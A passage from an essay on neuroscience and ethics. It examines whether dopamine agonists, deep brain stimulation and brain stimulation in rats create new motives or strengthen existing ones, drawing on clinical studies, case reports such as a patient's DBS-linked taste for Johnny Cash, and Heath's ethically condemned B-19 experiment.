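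People can therefore develop a compulsion on these drugs without having lost the dopamine neurons that Parkinson's disease destroys. This fits the overdose hypothesis, because their ventral striatum is healthy and the drug can overstimulate it. Whether Parkinson's disease adds to the risk is less clear. Doctors usually prescribe lower doses for restless legs, which may explain the lower rates. In one study, restless-legs patients took a third to a fifth of the doses used elsewhere. Of the treated patients, 2 percent had a disorder, compared with 2.5 percent of untreated ones.

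In *Increased risk for developing gambling disorder*, a study of Swedish registers, Wolfschlag and Håkansson (2021) also linked gambling disorder in the wider population to pramipexole, ropinirole and aripiprazole, an antipsychotic that partly activates dopamine receptors. The evidence is weakest for aripiprazole, because people who need an antipsychotic may already be more likely to have gambling problems.

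An experiment can rule out such differences. In *Dopamine Agonist Increases Risk Taking but Blunts Reward-Related Brain Activity*, Riba, Krämer and colleagues (2008) gave healthy volunteers pramipexole or a placebo, and neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which. On pramipexole the volunteers made riskier choices in a lottery task, but parts of their reward system responded less to unexpectedly large wins. The researchers suggest that gamblers on the drug chase bigger rewards to make up for this weak response. This seems to conflict with the overdose idea, but the two may be compatible, because a drug could make a possible win more attractive while dulling the response to an actual one. The volunteers did not become compulsive gamblers, so the experiment shows only that the drug can shift healthy people's choices toward risk.

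### After patients stop the drug

Compulsions usually fade when patients stop taking the agonist, though often slowly. Witt and colleagues describe a follow-up of 30 patients in which up to half still had symptoms one year after stopping, and 30 percent after two years. In another study they cite, every patient who stopped had recovered.

Most agonists leave the body within days. If they only raised drive or weakened restraint while they were present, the compulsions should end about as fast. The slow recovery suggests that the drug caused a change that outlasts it, such as a sensitized dopamine system or an urge that the patient acquired while learning too little from losses. But patients who stop an agonist usually still need other dopamine drugs, often at higher doses, and these might keep a compulsion going.

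The speed of recovery could help distinguish between the explanations. A learned attraction to slot machines should outlast the drug, while overeating caused by a temporary rise in appetite should end sooner. Researchers could check this by tracking gambling and eating separately in patients who stop taking the drug.

### Traits that came before the drug

In *Factors associated with dopaminergic drug-related pathological gambling in Parkinson disease* (2007), Valerie Voon and colleagues compared 21 patients who began gambling pathologically after starting medication with 42 patients who had no compulsions. The gamblers had developed Parkinson's disease at a younger age (p = 0.006) and scored higher on novelty seeking (p < 0.001). These p-values mean that the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure how large the differences were. Patient Care Online's *Parkinson's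 Pathological Gamblers Show Similar Traits* adds that the gamblers were worse at planning and more likely to have had an alcohol use disorder themselves or in their immediate family.

Voon's team recorded the personality scores after the gambling had begun, when the drug might already have changed how patients answered questions about thrills and risk. The same problem affects the higher impulsivity scores that *Impulsivity Traits in Parkinson's Disease*, a meta-analysis, reports in patients with active compulsions. Family alcohol history is better evidence because a patient's medication cannot have caused a parent's alcoholism.

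Leplow and colleagues matched 32 patients with compulsions to 32 without them who took equivalent doses, and asked both groups what they had been like before the diagnosis. Patients with compulsions more often recalled liking new activities (p = 0.03) and enjoying stressful situations (p = 0.04). The groups did not differ detectably in earlier mental disorders. Dose is unlikely to explain the differences because the groups were matched on it, but a patient who now gambles may remember himself as more adventurous than he was. The study also excluded people with past alcohol or drug abuse, so it could not test one of Voon's main findings.

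Doctors entered each diagnosis in the Swedish registers with its date, so the records do not depend on memory. In Wolfschlag and colleagues' analysis, people with an earlier alcohol use disorder had about four times the odds of gambling disorder (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 15.6). For other impulse control disorders, the odds were seven times as high in people with an earlier anxiety disorder (3.0 to 16.7) and almost six times as high in those with an earlier disorder involving drugs other than alcohol (1.8 to 18.2). The intervals are wide because the groups were small. "Earlier" means before the compulsion was diagnosed, so some of the anxiety may have begun after the disease or even after patients started the drug. Doctors are also more likely to notice a second problem in people already under psychiatric care.

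Some evidence suggests that personality alone does not explain these disorders. In *Parkinson's Disease*, Marín-Lahoz, Pagonabarraga and colleagues (2018) conclude that impulsivity makes the disorders more severe but does not cause them. However, they left out patients whose disorders doctors already knew about, which may have excluded some of the most impulsive people. Novelty seeking still appears in lists of risk factors, including the one in *Neuropsychiatric disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Heim and Djamshidian, 2025).

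Parkinson's patients as a group do not seem like natural gamblers. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* reports that doctors have generally described them as industrious, cautious, rigid and uninterested in novelty. But the disease begins years before diagnosis, so the loss of dopamine may already have muted their appetites by the time doctors meet them. In some patients, the drug might restore an earlier enthusiasm and then push it too far. To find out, researchers would need to know what the patients were like at 30 or 40.

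Most of these traits are susceptibilities rather than motives. Someone who enjoys novelty may not want to gamble, but he is more likely to try it, and the drug can then reinforce the behavior. HealthDay's *Impulse Control Disorders Common in Parkinson's Disease* lists a family history of gambling problems among the risk factors in Weintraub's survey. That history could reflect a shared liking for gambling or a shared way of responding to rewards. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, provides stronger evidence of an earlier motive. It found that patients with current compulsions more often had a history of impulse control disorders. If an earlier disorder involved the same behavior, the drug probably revived or strengthened an existing motive.

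### When most cases lack the risk factor

A trait can predispose people to compulsions even if most affected patients don't have it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 patients take an agonist, and that 200 of them have a trait that raises their risk of compulsions from 40 to 60 percent. About 120 patients with the trait would develop compulsions, compared with about 320 without it.

| Patients | Number | Risk | Affected |
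|---|---|---|---|
| With the trait | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| Without the trait | 800 | 40% | 320 |
| All | 1,000 | 44% | 440 |

The trait is a true risk factor, with an odds ratio of 2.25, but 320 of the 440 affected patients (73 percent) do not have it. A doctor who screened for the trait and withheld the drug from the 200 patients who have it would still see those 320 cases. The trait accounts for only 40 cases, because 80 of the 120 affected patients who have it would have developed a compulsion anyway, at the ordinary 40 percent risk.

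A genetic study from Barcelona found much the same pattern in real patients. In *DRD4 gene polymorphism and impulse control disorder induced by dopamine agonists*, Torres, Pérez-Montesino and colleagues (2024) examined 241 patients who had taken an agonist. Some carried a long form of the gene for the D4 dopamine receptor, in which a short stretch of DNA repeats seven or more times. Of the 59 carriers, 22 (37 percent) developed an impulse control disorder with serious consequences, compared with 37 of the 182 other patients (20 percent). After adjustment for other risk factors, carriers developed such a disorder at about twice the rate of the others (hazard ratio 1.95, 95 percent confidence interval 1.14 to 3.34). But most of the patients who developed one (37 of 59) did not carry the long form.

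Those 37 patients may have had other risk factors. Torres and colleagues combined the gene with sex, age at onset and dyskinesia (involuntary movements that the medication can cause). In a random pair of one affected and one unaffected patient, this combination would assign the affected one the higher risk score 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Unlike in Corvol's cohort, dose did not predict who developed a disorder. The researchers suggest that any dose may be enough in a susceptible person, but they studied patients retrospectively and excluded 657 others, so they could have missed an effect of dose.

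Other genetic findings are less certain. *Pathways and Genetic Determinants of Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, a review by Kalinderi, Papaliagkas and colleagues (2026), includes an odds ratio of 21 for a variant of the D1 receptor gene, but this estimate comes from a study of only 52 patients and has a confidence interval of 2 to 231. The same study reported an odds ratio of 3.8 for a variant near the D2 receptor gene, a result that agreed with one earlier study but not with others.

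Even a well-confirmed genetic link would not by itself distinguish a latent motive from a susceptibility, because genes can affect what people want before they take any drug. Kalinderi and colleagues describe a more helpful experiment with 200 healthy people, in which carriers of one long form of the D4 receptor gene became more inclined to gamble after a dose of levodopa. If carriers who haven't taken the drug gamble no more than other people, the gene affects how they respond to dopamine and is a susceptibility.

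### Old hobbies and an urge to kill cats

Group comparisons can show who is at risk, but not much about how a particular compulsion began. Scanferla and Djamshidian write that most of these disorders may grow out of a person's own hobbies or habits. A man who used to bet on football once a week and now bets all day has the same motive as before, only stronger or less restrained. The differences between men and women are consistent with this idea. Among Torres and colleagues' patients with impulsive behavior of any severity, the most common kind in men was hypersexuality (37 of 75), while in women it was gambling or buying (13 of 29). But upbringing and opportunity could produce the same pattern, and patients may find some behaviors easier to admit than others.

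Patients also develop less common compulsions. Some give away so much money that they endanger their finances. Most people limit their giving because they need the money, so a drug that weakens restraint or makes losses seem less important could release generosity that was already there. Others spend hours sorting objects or taking them apart, which doctors call punding. They often find the activity unrewarding but become irritable when interrupted. Like the patients who used whatever Lhermitte put in front of them, they may be carrying out a routine without any desire to do it. Some patients began using crack cocaine compulsively after they started an agonist. As with heroin, this doesn't necessarily mean they had a hidden craving before.

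An old hobby is a much weaker explanation for the behavior of two patients who harmed cats. One was arrested for maiming and killing dozens of cats after he started ropinirole, and he stopped once he was off the drug. The other adopted cats while his pramipexole dose was increasing, then felt an uncontrollable urge to kill them. His actions distressed and confused him.

Scanferla and Djamshidian mention no earlier cruelty to animals in either man, though a hidden cruelty could explain both cases. They discuss the cases alongside the problems that Parkinson's disease can cause with moral judgment and understanding other minds. Such problems might remove a reason not to hurt a cat, but they would not make anyone want to hurt one. If the second man adopted the cats out of affection, amplification in the multiplying version of the model cannot explain his urge either, since a stronger drive would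 only have made him want more cats.

His distress suggests that he still disapproved of what he was doing and that the urge overcame his disapproval. That makes him a better candidate for a new motive than the gamblers. But two patients are very few among all those who take these drugs, and some people become violent toward animals for unrelated reasons. The first man's recovery after stopping ropinirole suggests that the drug caused his behavior, although his arrest might also have stopped him. His family and neighbors could say whether he had ever hurt an animal before. If he had lived among cats for decades without hurting them, it is unlikely that he had always wanted to kill them.

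## A new taste in music under deep brain stimulation

After a patient stops a dopamine drug, the compulsion may take months to fade, and other drugs may keep it going. Deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes continuously stimulate a brain region, allows a faster comparison between behavior with and without treatment because the current stops as soon as the battery runs down. One Dutch patient developed a devotion to Johnny Cash's music during stimulation and lost it when the current stopped.

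### Mr. B. and "Ring of Fire"

Mr. B. was 59 and had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years when he came to a hospital in Amsterdam. He feared uncertainty, hoarded things and constantly sought reassurance, and neither drugs nor therapy had helped enough. In December 2006 surgeons implanted electrodes at the nucleus accumbens on both sides of his brain. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014) report in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* that within six months his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and confident, and began to call himself "Mr. B. II."

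Music had never mattered much to him. For decades he had listened to Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and, above all, the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation he heard Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and it moved him deeply. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years played almost nothing else, without tiring of it. He especially liked Cash's fuller voice in performances from the 1970s and 1980s. While he listened he paced the room and felt like the hero of a film. But whenever the stimulators ran down or accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and played his old favorites again.

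This case is one of the clearest candidates for a new target, because the new taste was specific and the patient had decades of stable tastes to compare it with. His account of his earlier tastes is also easier to believe than the schoolteacher's account of his sexual history, because people often hide sexual interests but have little reason to hide a liking for country music.

Mr. B. stopped playing Cash when the stimulators were off, which is also evidence against a latent taste. By then he knew Cash's songs thoroughly and had all the recordings at home. If he had always been disposed to love Cash and had only needed to hear him, he should have kept playing the songs. However, his anxiety may have returned at the same time, and he might well have preferred songs he had known since his youth when he was anxious.

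Amplification cannot explain why he switched, because multiplying two pulls by the same number does not change their order. If the Stones had a pull of 4 for him before surgery and Cash had a pull of 1, tripling his drive to hear music would raise them to 12 and 3, and he would still choose the Stones. Release has the same problem, since removing an equal restraint from both would leave the Stones ahead, and it is hard to see what would have restrained him from playing Cash in particular. Loss of selectivity does not fit either. If the boundary between the two had blurred, Cash would have gained some of the Stones' appeal, but Mr. B. would have had no reason to drop the Stones.

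de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017), in *Becoming more oneself?*, interviewed the same man under the name Adrian and point out that he already liked listening to music. But that liking would not have predicted that he would stop playing the band he liked best.

### Other explanations for the change

Perhaps stimulation made any music intensely rewarding, and Mr. B. became attached to whatever he happened to hear. He would still have acquired a new target, but it would have been Cash only by chance. The timing counts somewhat against this. His doctors had found effective settings within six weeks of surgery, so he probably heard many other songs, including some by the Stones, in the four months or so before he heard "Ring of Fire." A learned attraction should also have lasted for a while after the current stopped, but his old taste returned immediately.

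Mantione and colleagues suggest that the accumbens might encode a musical preference by itself, without any experience of that kind of music. This seems unlikely, because the electrodes delivered the same pulses whatever Mr. B. was hearing and so carried no information about Cash. They also suggest that stimulation changed how a wider network responds to rhythm and tone, which fits better with other research on music. *Music-Evoked Emotions* reports that the connection between the accumbens and the auditory cortex, measured while people listen, predicts whether they decide to buy a song. On this account, stimulation made Mr. B. susceptible to a certain kind of sound, which he then happened to hear on the radio.

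Mr. B.'s exclusive listening looks a little like a new compulsion, and a man who used to hoard might be expected to buy every CD. His doctors reply that he listened because he enjoyed it, not out of anxiety, and felt no discomfort when something prevented him. They are relying on his own account, but after 46 years of compulsions he presumably knew what one felt like.

The doctors take his new self-image more seriously as an explanation. Cash's songs suited the confident Mr. B. II, who remarked that "it seems as if Johnny Cash goes together with DBS." Stimulation may therefore have changed his taste indirectly, by making him more confident. His confidence could have faded when the stimulation stopped, which would explain why he returned to his old records. But even if he acquired the taste this way, it would still be new.

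Relief from illness is harder to separate from stimulation because the two came and went together. Mr. B. fell ill at 13, before most people's musical tastes settle. He told de Haan and colleagues that he was arriving at the "natural Adrian," the man he would have been without the disorder. Even if he would have developed this taste in a healthier life, that doesn't mean he already had it. And if relief explained his new taste, other patients who improved should have developed new tastes too. Of the 18 patients in the interview study, 11 had responded to the treatment, yet participants generally did not take up different hobbies or interests.

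A few simple tests would have helped. Mantione and colleagues report no blinded switching, in which neither Mr. B. nor an observer would know whether the current was on. They do not say how often or for how long the stimulators had stopped. They also do not report playing him other unfamiliar music, which could have shown whether he would become attached to any singer, to any low male voice, or only to Cash.

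The doctors may also have missed a chance to test whether relief from symptoms sustained Mr. B.'s taste for Cash. His wife was unhappy with how he had changed, so the doctors tried other settings, but his compulsions returned immediately. Neither account reports what he listened to at those settings. If he had kept playing Cash, relief could hardly have been what sustained the taste.

His wife's complaints also show that stimulation changed more than his taste in music. He talked to strangers in shops and did not notice when he annoyed people. "This is not the man I married," she said. His social restraint had probably weakened. That does not explain his new liking for Cash, but it would be easy to miss because the 2014 report on his musical taste does not mention it.

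### Stimulation in Parkinson's disease

Mr. B. is one patient, so his case cannot show how often stimulation creates a motive. Doctors use deep brain stimulation much more often for Parkinson's disease, usually in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. Its upper part connects mainly with areas for movement, and its lower and inner parts connect more with areas for emotion and motivation. An electrode has several contacts at different depths, so doctors can choose which part to stimulate.

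Surgery ends compulsions more often than it starts them. Scherrer, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, combined 12 studies of 582 patients. Before surgery, 28 percent had an impulse control disorder; 6 to 12 months afterwards, 6 percent did. Of the 162 patients who had a disorder before surgery, 86 percent improved and 68 percent recovered fully.

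Compulsions that end after surgery probably do so mainly because stimulation controls movement well enough for patients to take less medication. In one study that Scherrer and colleagues cite, the average dose of dopamine drugs fell by 73 percent. Scanferla and Djamshidian describe a 12-month study that included patients who did not have surgery. The surgical patients' compulsions improved early on, largely because of lower doses, but by the end the two groups did not differ significantly. The end of a compulsion after surgery is therefore weak evidence that the current acted on the motive itself. Lower doses can ease compulsions, but *Mood Effects After Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* reports that patients who stop the drugs completely may gradually lose motivation and pleasure.

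Some patients develop a compulsion only after surgery. Scherrer and colleagues counted 38 such cases, most of them temporary. The risk factors were personality disorders, involuntary movements and higher doses of medication after the operation. A personality disorder usually begins long before surgery, but it could reflect a latent motive, weak restraint or a susceptibility, so its link to new compulsions does not favor one explanation.

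*Effects of STN and GPi Deep Brain Stimulation on Impulse Control Disorders* reviews the records of 159 patients and reports worse results. Some of these patients had electrodes in the internal globus pallidus, another structure involved in movement. Only two of the seven patients with an impulse control disorder before surgery recovered, and 17 others developed one afterwards. But those seven were only 4 percent of the patients, far below the 28 percent in the combined studies, so doctors may have overlooked some disorders before surgery and later recorded them as new.

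Poor record-keeping is a wider problem. According to *Medications, Deep Brain Stimulation, and Other Factors Influencing Impulse Control Disorders*, 67 percent of centers in a research network had seen new cases of these disorders after surgery, but only 13 percent consistently used formal tools to assess them. Without a careful assessment before the operation, nobody can tell whether a compulsion is new or the patient had been hiding it.

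Stimulation may also weaken restraint directly. In *Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects*, 19 patients had to respond quickly to one signal and hold back at another. With stimulation on, they reacted faster but failed to hold back more often. The effect seems to depend on where the electrode sits. Scherrer and colleagues describe a study of patients whose two electrodes sat at different depths, which traced the failures to the lower part of the subthalamic nucleus. They conclude that stimulation confined to the upper part does not impair this kind of control and may improve it.

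Scanferla and Djamshidian mention computer models in which stimulation mostly speeds up decisions, while dopamine drugs change how people weigh rewards and risks. This could explain why faster, more impulsive responses after surgery do not usually lead to more gambling.

Hypomania, a state of high mood and energy milder than full mania, is the change most like a sudden rise in drive. *Psychiatric Outcomes of Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* links it to stimulation of the inner and lower parts of the nucleus. *Theta Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation* describes 22 patients who became euphoric when doctors first adjusted their stimulators. In each case, the researchers could identify the electrode contact responsible. All 22 were chosen because they had this reaction, so the study can't show how common it is.

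Some patients with mania or hypomania after surgery gambled or drove dangerously, according to *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*. Doctors could usually end the episode by turning down the current or switching to a higher contact on the electrode. The patients' interests broadened all at once, as one would expect from a stronger drive or weaker restraint. None of them is known to have replaced one settled preference with another, as Mr. B. did.

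The same review lists earlier psychiatric illness as a probable trigger, and *Depression history modulates effects of subthalamic nucleus topography on neuropsychological outcomes* offers some evidence that a patient's history affects the response to stimulation. Among 42 patients, the position of the active contact was related to 3 of 18 measures of mood and thinking, but among those with a history of depression it was related to 10. With so few patients and so many comparisons, some of these links could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, a history of depression makes patients more susceptible to the effects of stimulation.

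### Feeling changed or restored

Ethicists disagree about whether deep brain stimulation changes personality. In 2018 Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen questioned whether there was enough evidence for the many claims that it does, and called for better trials. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (2018), Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues agreed that ethicists should match their claims to the evidence, but argued that the trials Gilbert's group wanted might not be able to show whether stimulation directly causes such changes.

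Switching the current off for an afternoon could show whether a taste like Mr. B.'s depends on stimulation, but it would miss a change that takes months to develop or that comes from having time for friends again. A longer trial could compare real stimulation with sham stimulation, in which the patient has the electrodes but no current. This comparison matters because patients' expectations can affect the results. In one depression trial that de Haan and colleagues cite, 3 of 15 patients improved with real stimulation and 2 of 14 with the sham version. As of 2021, according to Wilt, Merner and colleagues in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, research on personality change lacked randomized trials.

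Personality changes are also hard to measure. Ineichen, Baumann-Vogel and Christen (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, estimated that more than 100,000 people had received the treatment over 25 years, but still saw a need for more reliable ways to assess complex personality changes. Even a good questionnaire might miss a case like Mr. B.'s, because few would include a question about which singer a patient prefers.

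Without such trials, patients' own reports are some of the best evidence available. De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Under stimulation, 13 felt more like themselves, four felt they had not changed as people, and one felt less like herself. The researchers deliberately chose a varied group, so these numbers do not estimate how common each experience is. Several patients described old interests coming back. One man had lost interest in the news, museums and films before the operation and now enjoyed them all. Release is a natural description of his case, because illness had suppressed motives he already had.

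Others were disturbed when an ordinary desire grew stronger. One woman, who had been content to have sex about once every two weeks, suddenly wanted it all the time. She said it felt as if someone else with these urges were standing next to her. After her therapist changed the settings, she said, "now it's me again." She wanted her own partner, so this was a stronger form of a desire she already had, yet it felt alien to her. Mr. B.'s love of Cash is a much better candidate for a new motive, and it felt entirely his own. Whether a motive feels authentic is therefore a poor guide to whether the person already had it.

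Patients may also fail to notice changes that others see. De Haan and colleagues cite a study of 40 people with Parkinson's disease three months after surgery. Relatives found the patients more impulsive and less thoughtful, but the patients did not report this. Relatives can be wrong too, particularly if they met the patient after the illness began. Mr. B.'s wife could say that he was not the man she had married, but he had probably been ill since he was 13.

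### Heath's attempt to create a desire

Mr. B.'s doctors changed his taste in music by accident, but Robert Heath, an American psychiatrist who ran an electrical stimulation program at Tulane University, deliberately tried to give a gay man sexual desire for women. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) describes the patient, known as B-19, a 24-year-old with temporal lobe epilepsy and suicidal depression. Heath implanted electrodes in several regions of his brain, including the septal area, which is near the nucleus accumbens and which Heath associated with pleasure.

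The experiment should never have happened. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, according to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality*, so he was in a poor position to refuse. His attraction to men needed no treatment, though psychiatrists then classed homosexuality as a disorder. The New York Review of Books argues that Heath treated the patient as sick when much of the sickness lay in a society that made gay people ashamed. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) reports that the program involved about 100 patients over three decades and that two of the first had died of brain abscesses, so the risks were clear before B-19 took part.

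Heath's method relied on both arousal and learning. Before stimulation, a heterosexual pornographic film had repelled B-19. Heath then gave him a button to stimulate his own brain. In some sessions B-19 stimulated his septal area more than a thousand times, and he protested when staff took the button away. He became sexually aroused and responded more to the film. Finally, Heath paid a 21-year-old woman to have sex with B-19 in the laboratory while current passed through the electrodes, and recorded B-19's brain activity. Heath hoped that B-19 would come to associate the pleasure with women, as the man with epilepsy may have come to associate pleasure with safety pins.

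What B-19 did under those conditions is poor evidence that he desired women. The psychiatrist Gregory Berns remarked that with septal stimulation B-19 "could probably have sex with anything placed in front of him." General arousal can overcome indifference or even distaste without making the partner attractive, and the woman was the only partner available. B-19 was also in custody, which gave him a reason to produce the result his psychiatrist wanted. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without proper controls and reading what he wanted into the data.

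B-19's later behavior matters more, but accounts of it conflict. Heath said that B-19 remained heterosexual and had a ten-month affair with a married woman. The Tulane Hullabaloo's *Tulane Medical School's controversial history of gay conversion therapy* reports that he had sex with both men and women in the 11 months after the procedure. If so, his attraction to men had not gone away. The affair, if it took place, could reflect a new desire, an earlier bisexual interest, or a man trying to conform after his father, army and doctor had all treated his sexuality as a failing. Evidence of a lasting attraction to women would have to come from times when the current was off, he was free to choose, and he had nothing to gain by pleasing Heath.

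## Stimulation experiments in rats

We can't tell from B-19's later sex life what Heath's experiment did to him, partly because nobody knew what he had wanted before the operation. Experimenters know far more about a laboratory rat, because they can control what it eats and which objects it meets, and it has no reason to hide an old interest. They can also give other rats the same surgery without working stimulation, and choose which object is present when the stimulation comes on. But a rat can't describe what it wants, so experimenters have to infer its motives from what it approaches, avoids and will work for.

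### Eating, drinking and gnawing

Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus can make an animal eat just after a full meal. Most psychologists thought the current did this by turning on hunger, as Chisholm (1971) explains in *Electrically elicited behavior in the rat*. Stimulated rats that were full but slightly thirsty would leave their water to do something they had learned to do for food. The more they ate, the more current it took to make them eat again. Rats that had learned during stimulation which bar to press for food also pressed that bar after 48 hours without food.

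Elliot Valenstein doubted that the hypothalamus had a fixed center for each drive. In *Modification of motivated behavior elicited by electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus* (1968), he, Verne Cox and Jan Kakolewski gave rats food pellets, a bottle of water and a wooden wedge. If a rat did nothing consistent when they stimulated it, they repeated the stimulation for 30 seconds every five minutes through at least two nights. Once a rat reliably ate, drank or gnawed, they removed the object it was using and left the electrode and current unchanged. A rat that had been eating might then start to drink or gnaw, just as consistently as it had eaten. Chisholm writes that it was always possible to produce such a switch, but the researchers write in their abstract only that an animal "may" switch.

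If the current had been turning on a hunger circuit, a rat without food should have looked for food. Stimulated rats also groomed their tails, shuffled their pellets around and hoarded, and it seemed far-fetched to propose a separate drive for each of these. Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski (1970), in *Reexamination of the role of the hypothalamus in motivation*, argued that the hypothalamus was much less anatomically specialized than most researchers assumed. The hunger theory had another problem. In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), every rat that ate when stimulated also worked hard to receive the stimulation, and it is odd that an animal would work to make itself hungry. (It is less odd if the current makes food more attractive without causing the discomfort of hunger.)

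Other researchers argued that stimulation activates specific drives. Devor, Wise and colleagues, in *Physiological control of hypothalamically elicited feeding and drinking*, tested 17 rats that both ate and drank when stimulated. Food reduced only their stimulated eating, and water reduced only their stimulated drinking, so the two behaviors still depended on hunger and thirst. One electrode may excite several systems, because its current also affects nerve fibers passing through the area. *Introducing the PLOS ONE Collection on the neuroscience of reward* describes an experiment by Urstadt and Berridge that used light to excite only local neurons. Exciting one part of the lateral hypothalamus readily produced feeding, while exciting two nearby areas did not, so there is more specialization than an electrode can reveal.

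Valenstein's experiment is weak evidence that stimulation creates motives, because ordinary rats already eat, drink and gnaw wood. The current may have raised the drive toward food, water and wood alike, so that each rat pursued whichever attracted it most, then the next when that was gone. If so, hungry rats should have become eaters, but Valenstein and Cox found that rats deprived of food were as likely to become drinkers as eaters.

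The 1968 abstract suggests that rats learn to associate stimulation with a particular act. In later studies, rats that had spent longer with their first object took longer to switch, which would make sense if they had learned to use it. But when Chisholm had rats drink during 30-second bursts of stimulation, this did not change which behavior the current first produced. Learning seems to have strengthened a rat's choice of object but not to explain why the rat made that choice.

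### Rats that kill mice

All rats eat and drink, but only some kill mice. Killing is therefore a better test of whether stimulation can only strengthen a motive the animal already has.

In doctoral research that led to a 1971 paper, the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp produced two kinds of attack by stimulating rats' brains. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* describes them as an angry attack on another rat and a "quiet bite" at a mouse, as in hunting. Rats worked to turn off the current that caused the angry attack and to turn on the current that caused the quiet bite. This suggests that the quiet bite involved something like wanting and was not just a jaw reflex.

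Stimulated attack also depends on having something to attack. According to *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression*, when experimenters excite neurons that can trigger attack, a mouse alone in its cage only moves around slightly more. *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* reports that certain neurons in the lateral hypothalamus drive mice to attack prey, partly by suppressing defensive reactions, so exciting them may partly release an existing motive.

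These results do not show whether stimulation can make a rat kill mice if it normally leaves them alone. To find out, researchers would need to compare natural killers with natural non-killers that receive the same current. If only the killers attack, the current is amplifying or releasing a motive they already had. If the non-killers attack as readily, we cannot tell from their behavior before stimulation where the motive came from.

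Pierre Karli, a French neurobiologist, had shown that rats differ sharply in whether they naturally kill mice. *Killing behaviors in rodents*, a 2026 review, reports that 70 percent of his wild rats killed mice, compared with 12 percent of his laboratory rats. Rats that killed in the first three trials continued to do so, while those that had not killed within the first week never did. Karli offered some non-killers mouse meat, which they ate, and then left each with a live mouse. Three quarters of them starved to death rather than kill it. They had the opportunity to kill and a very strong reason to do so, so it is hard to believe that they had a latent motive to kill.

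Yet when Karli damaged the frontal cortex on both sides in rats that had never killed, they began to kill mice. This looks like Jackson's release, because wild rats hunt and laboratory rats presumably inherit much of the same wiring. The damage seems to have released an inherited ability to hunt rather than a wish that these rats had been holding back. Karli wrote that the starving rats showed a "friendly interest" in the mouse, which seems unlikely in an animal struggling not to attack.

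In other rats, an inherited drive extended to an unusual object. Karli housed pregnant non-killer rats with a mouse, which they ignored for weeks. A day or two before giving birth, 70 percent of them began to fetch, hold and groom the mouse, and the rest did so after the birth. The urge to care for young is innate in rats, but they had not previously directed it at the mouse. In a later experiment by other researchers, rats with damage to the lateral septum or a nearby area killed and ate young rats, which undamaged rats never did. In both cases, the rats seem to have become less selective about the targets of their behavior.

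### A lever that meant salt

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on a salt experiment that measured only the firing of neurons. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published a version that tested the rats' behavior. (Berridge's co-author on the addiction review was a different Robinson, Terry.) Whenever a metal lever slid into the chamber, they squirted water as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to shrink from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium, a state the rats had never experienced. The first time the lever reappeared, before they had tasted salt in this state, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it.

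The rats had no chance to learn that salt had become pleasant, so their bodily state must have directly changed how strongly the lever attracted them, as in Zhang and colleagues' model. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* credits the psychologist Frederick Toates with this idea.

The attraction to the lever was new, since the rats had recoiled from it before. The appetite for salt behind it was innate and had gone unused only because laboratory food contains plenty of sodium. If Robinson and Berridge had used a different object to signal the salt, the rats would presumably have gnawed that one. Whether the rats "already" wanted the lever therefore has no single answer, because they were already disposed to want salt when they needed it, but only training had given them a reason to approach the lever.

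The brain mechanism is less certain. Berridge attributes wanting largely to the dopamine system, but *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect rats' salt appetite. Inactivating the accumbens itself did reduce their motivation for salt, so the region seems to matter, though dopamine's role there is unclear.

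### Choosing what a rat will want

In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) tried to choose what a rat would want. They used optogenetics, in which a virus makes neurons sensitive to light, and shone a laser into the central part of the amygdala through an optical fiber. Control rats also received the laser, but their virus did not make the neurons respond to light.

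In the first experiment, rats could poke their noses into one hole for sugar or another for an intravenous dose of cocaine. Control rats chose the two about equally. For five of the other rats the laser came on with the sugar, and for six it came on with the cocaine. By the fourth day these 11 rats chose the reward paired with the laser 87 percent of the time. When only one hole was available, they took about 3 seconds on average to poke it if it was paired with the laser and 97 seconds if it was not.

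A general increase in drive cannot explain this, just as it cannot explain Mr. B.'s switch to Cash. The rats also cannot have been revealing a taste they already had, because the experimenters decided which reward came with the laser. But sugar and cocaine are both rewarding without the laser, so the experiment shows that stimulation can focus a rat's motivation, but not that it can make a rat want something it didn't already find rewarding.

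In the second experiment, a metal rod wrapped in electrified wire stuck out from the chamber wall, and the laser turned on whenever a rat came within two centimeters of it. Control rats touched the rod once or twice and then kept away, often kicking bedding toward it as rats do with a threat. Rats with working stimulation flinched at each shock just as the controls did, but they returned within seconds or minutes. They received an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. Many also chewed the rod and took shocks to the mouth.

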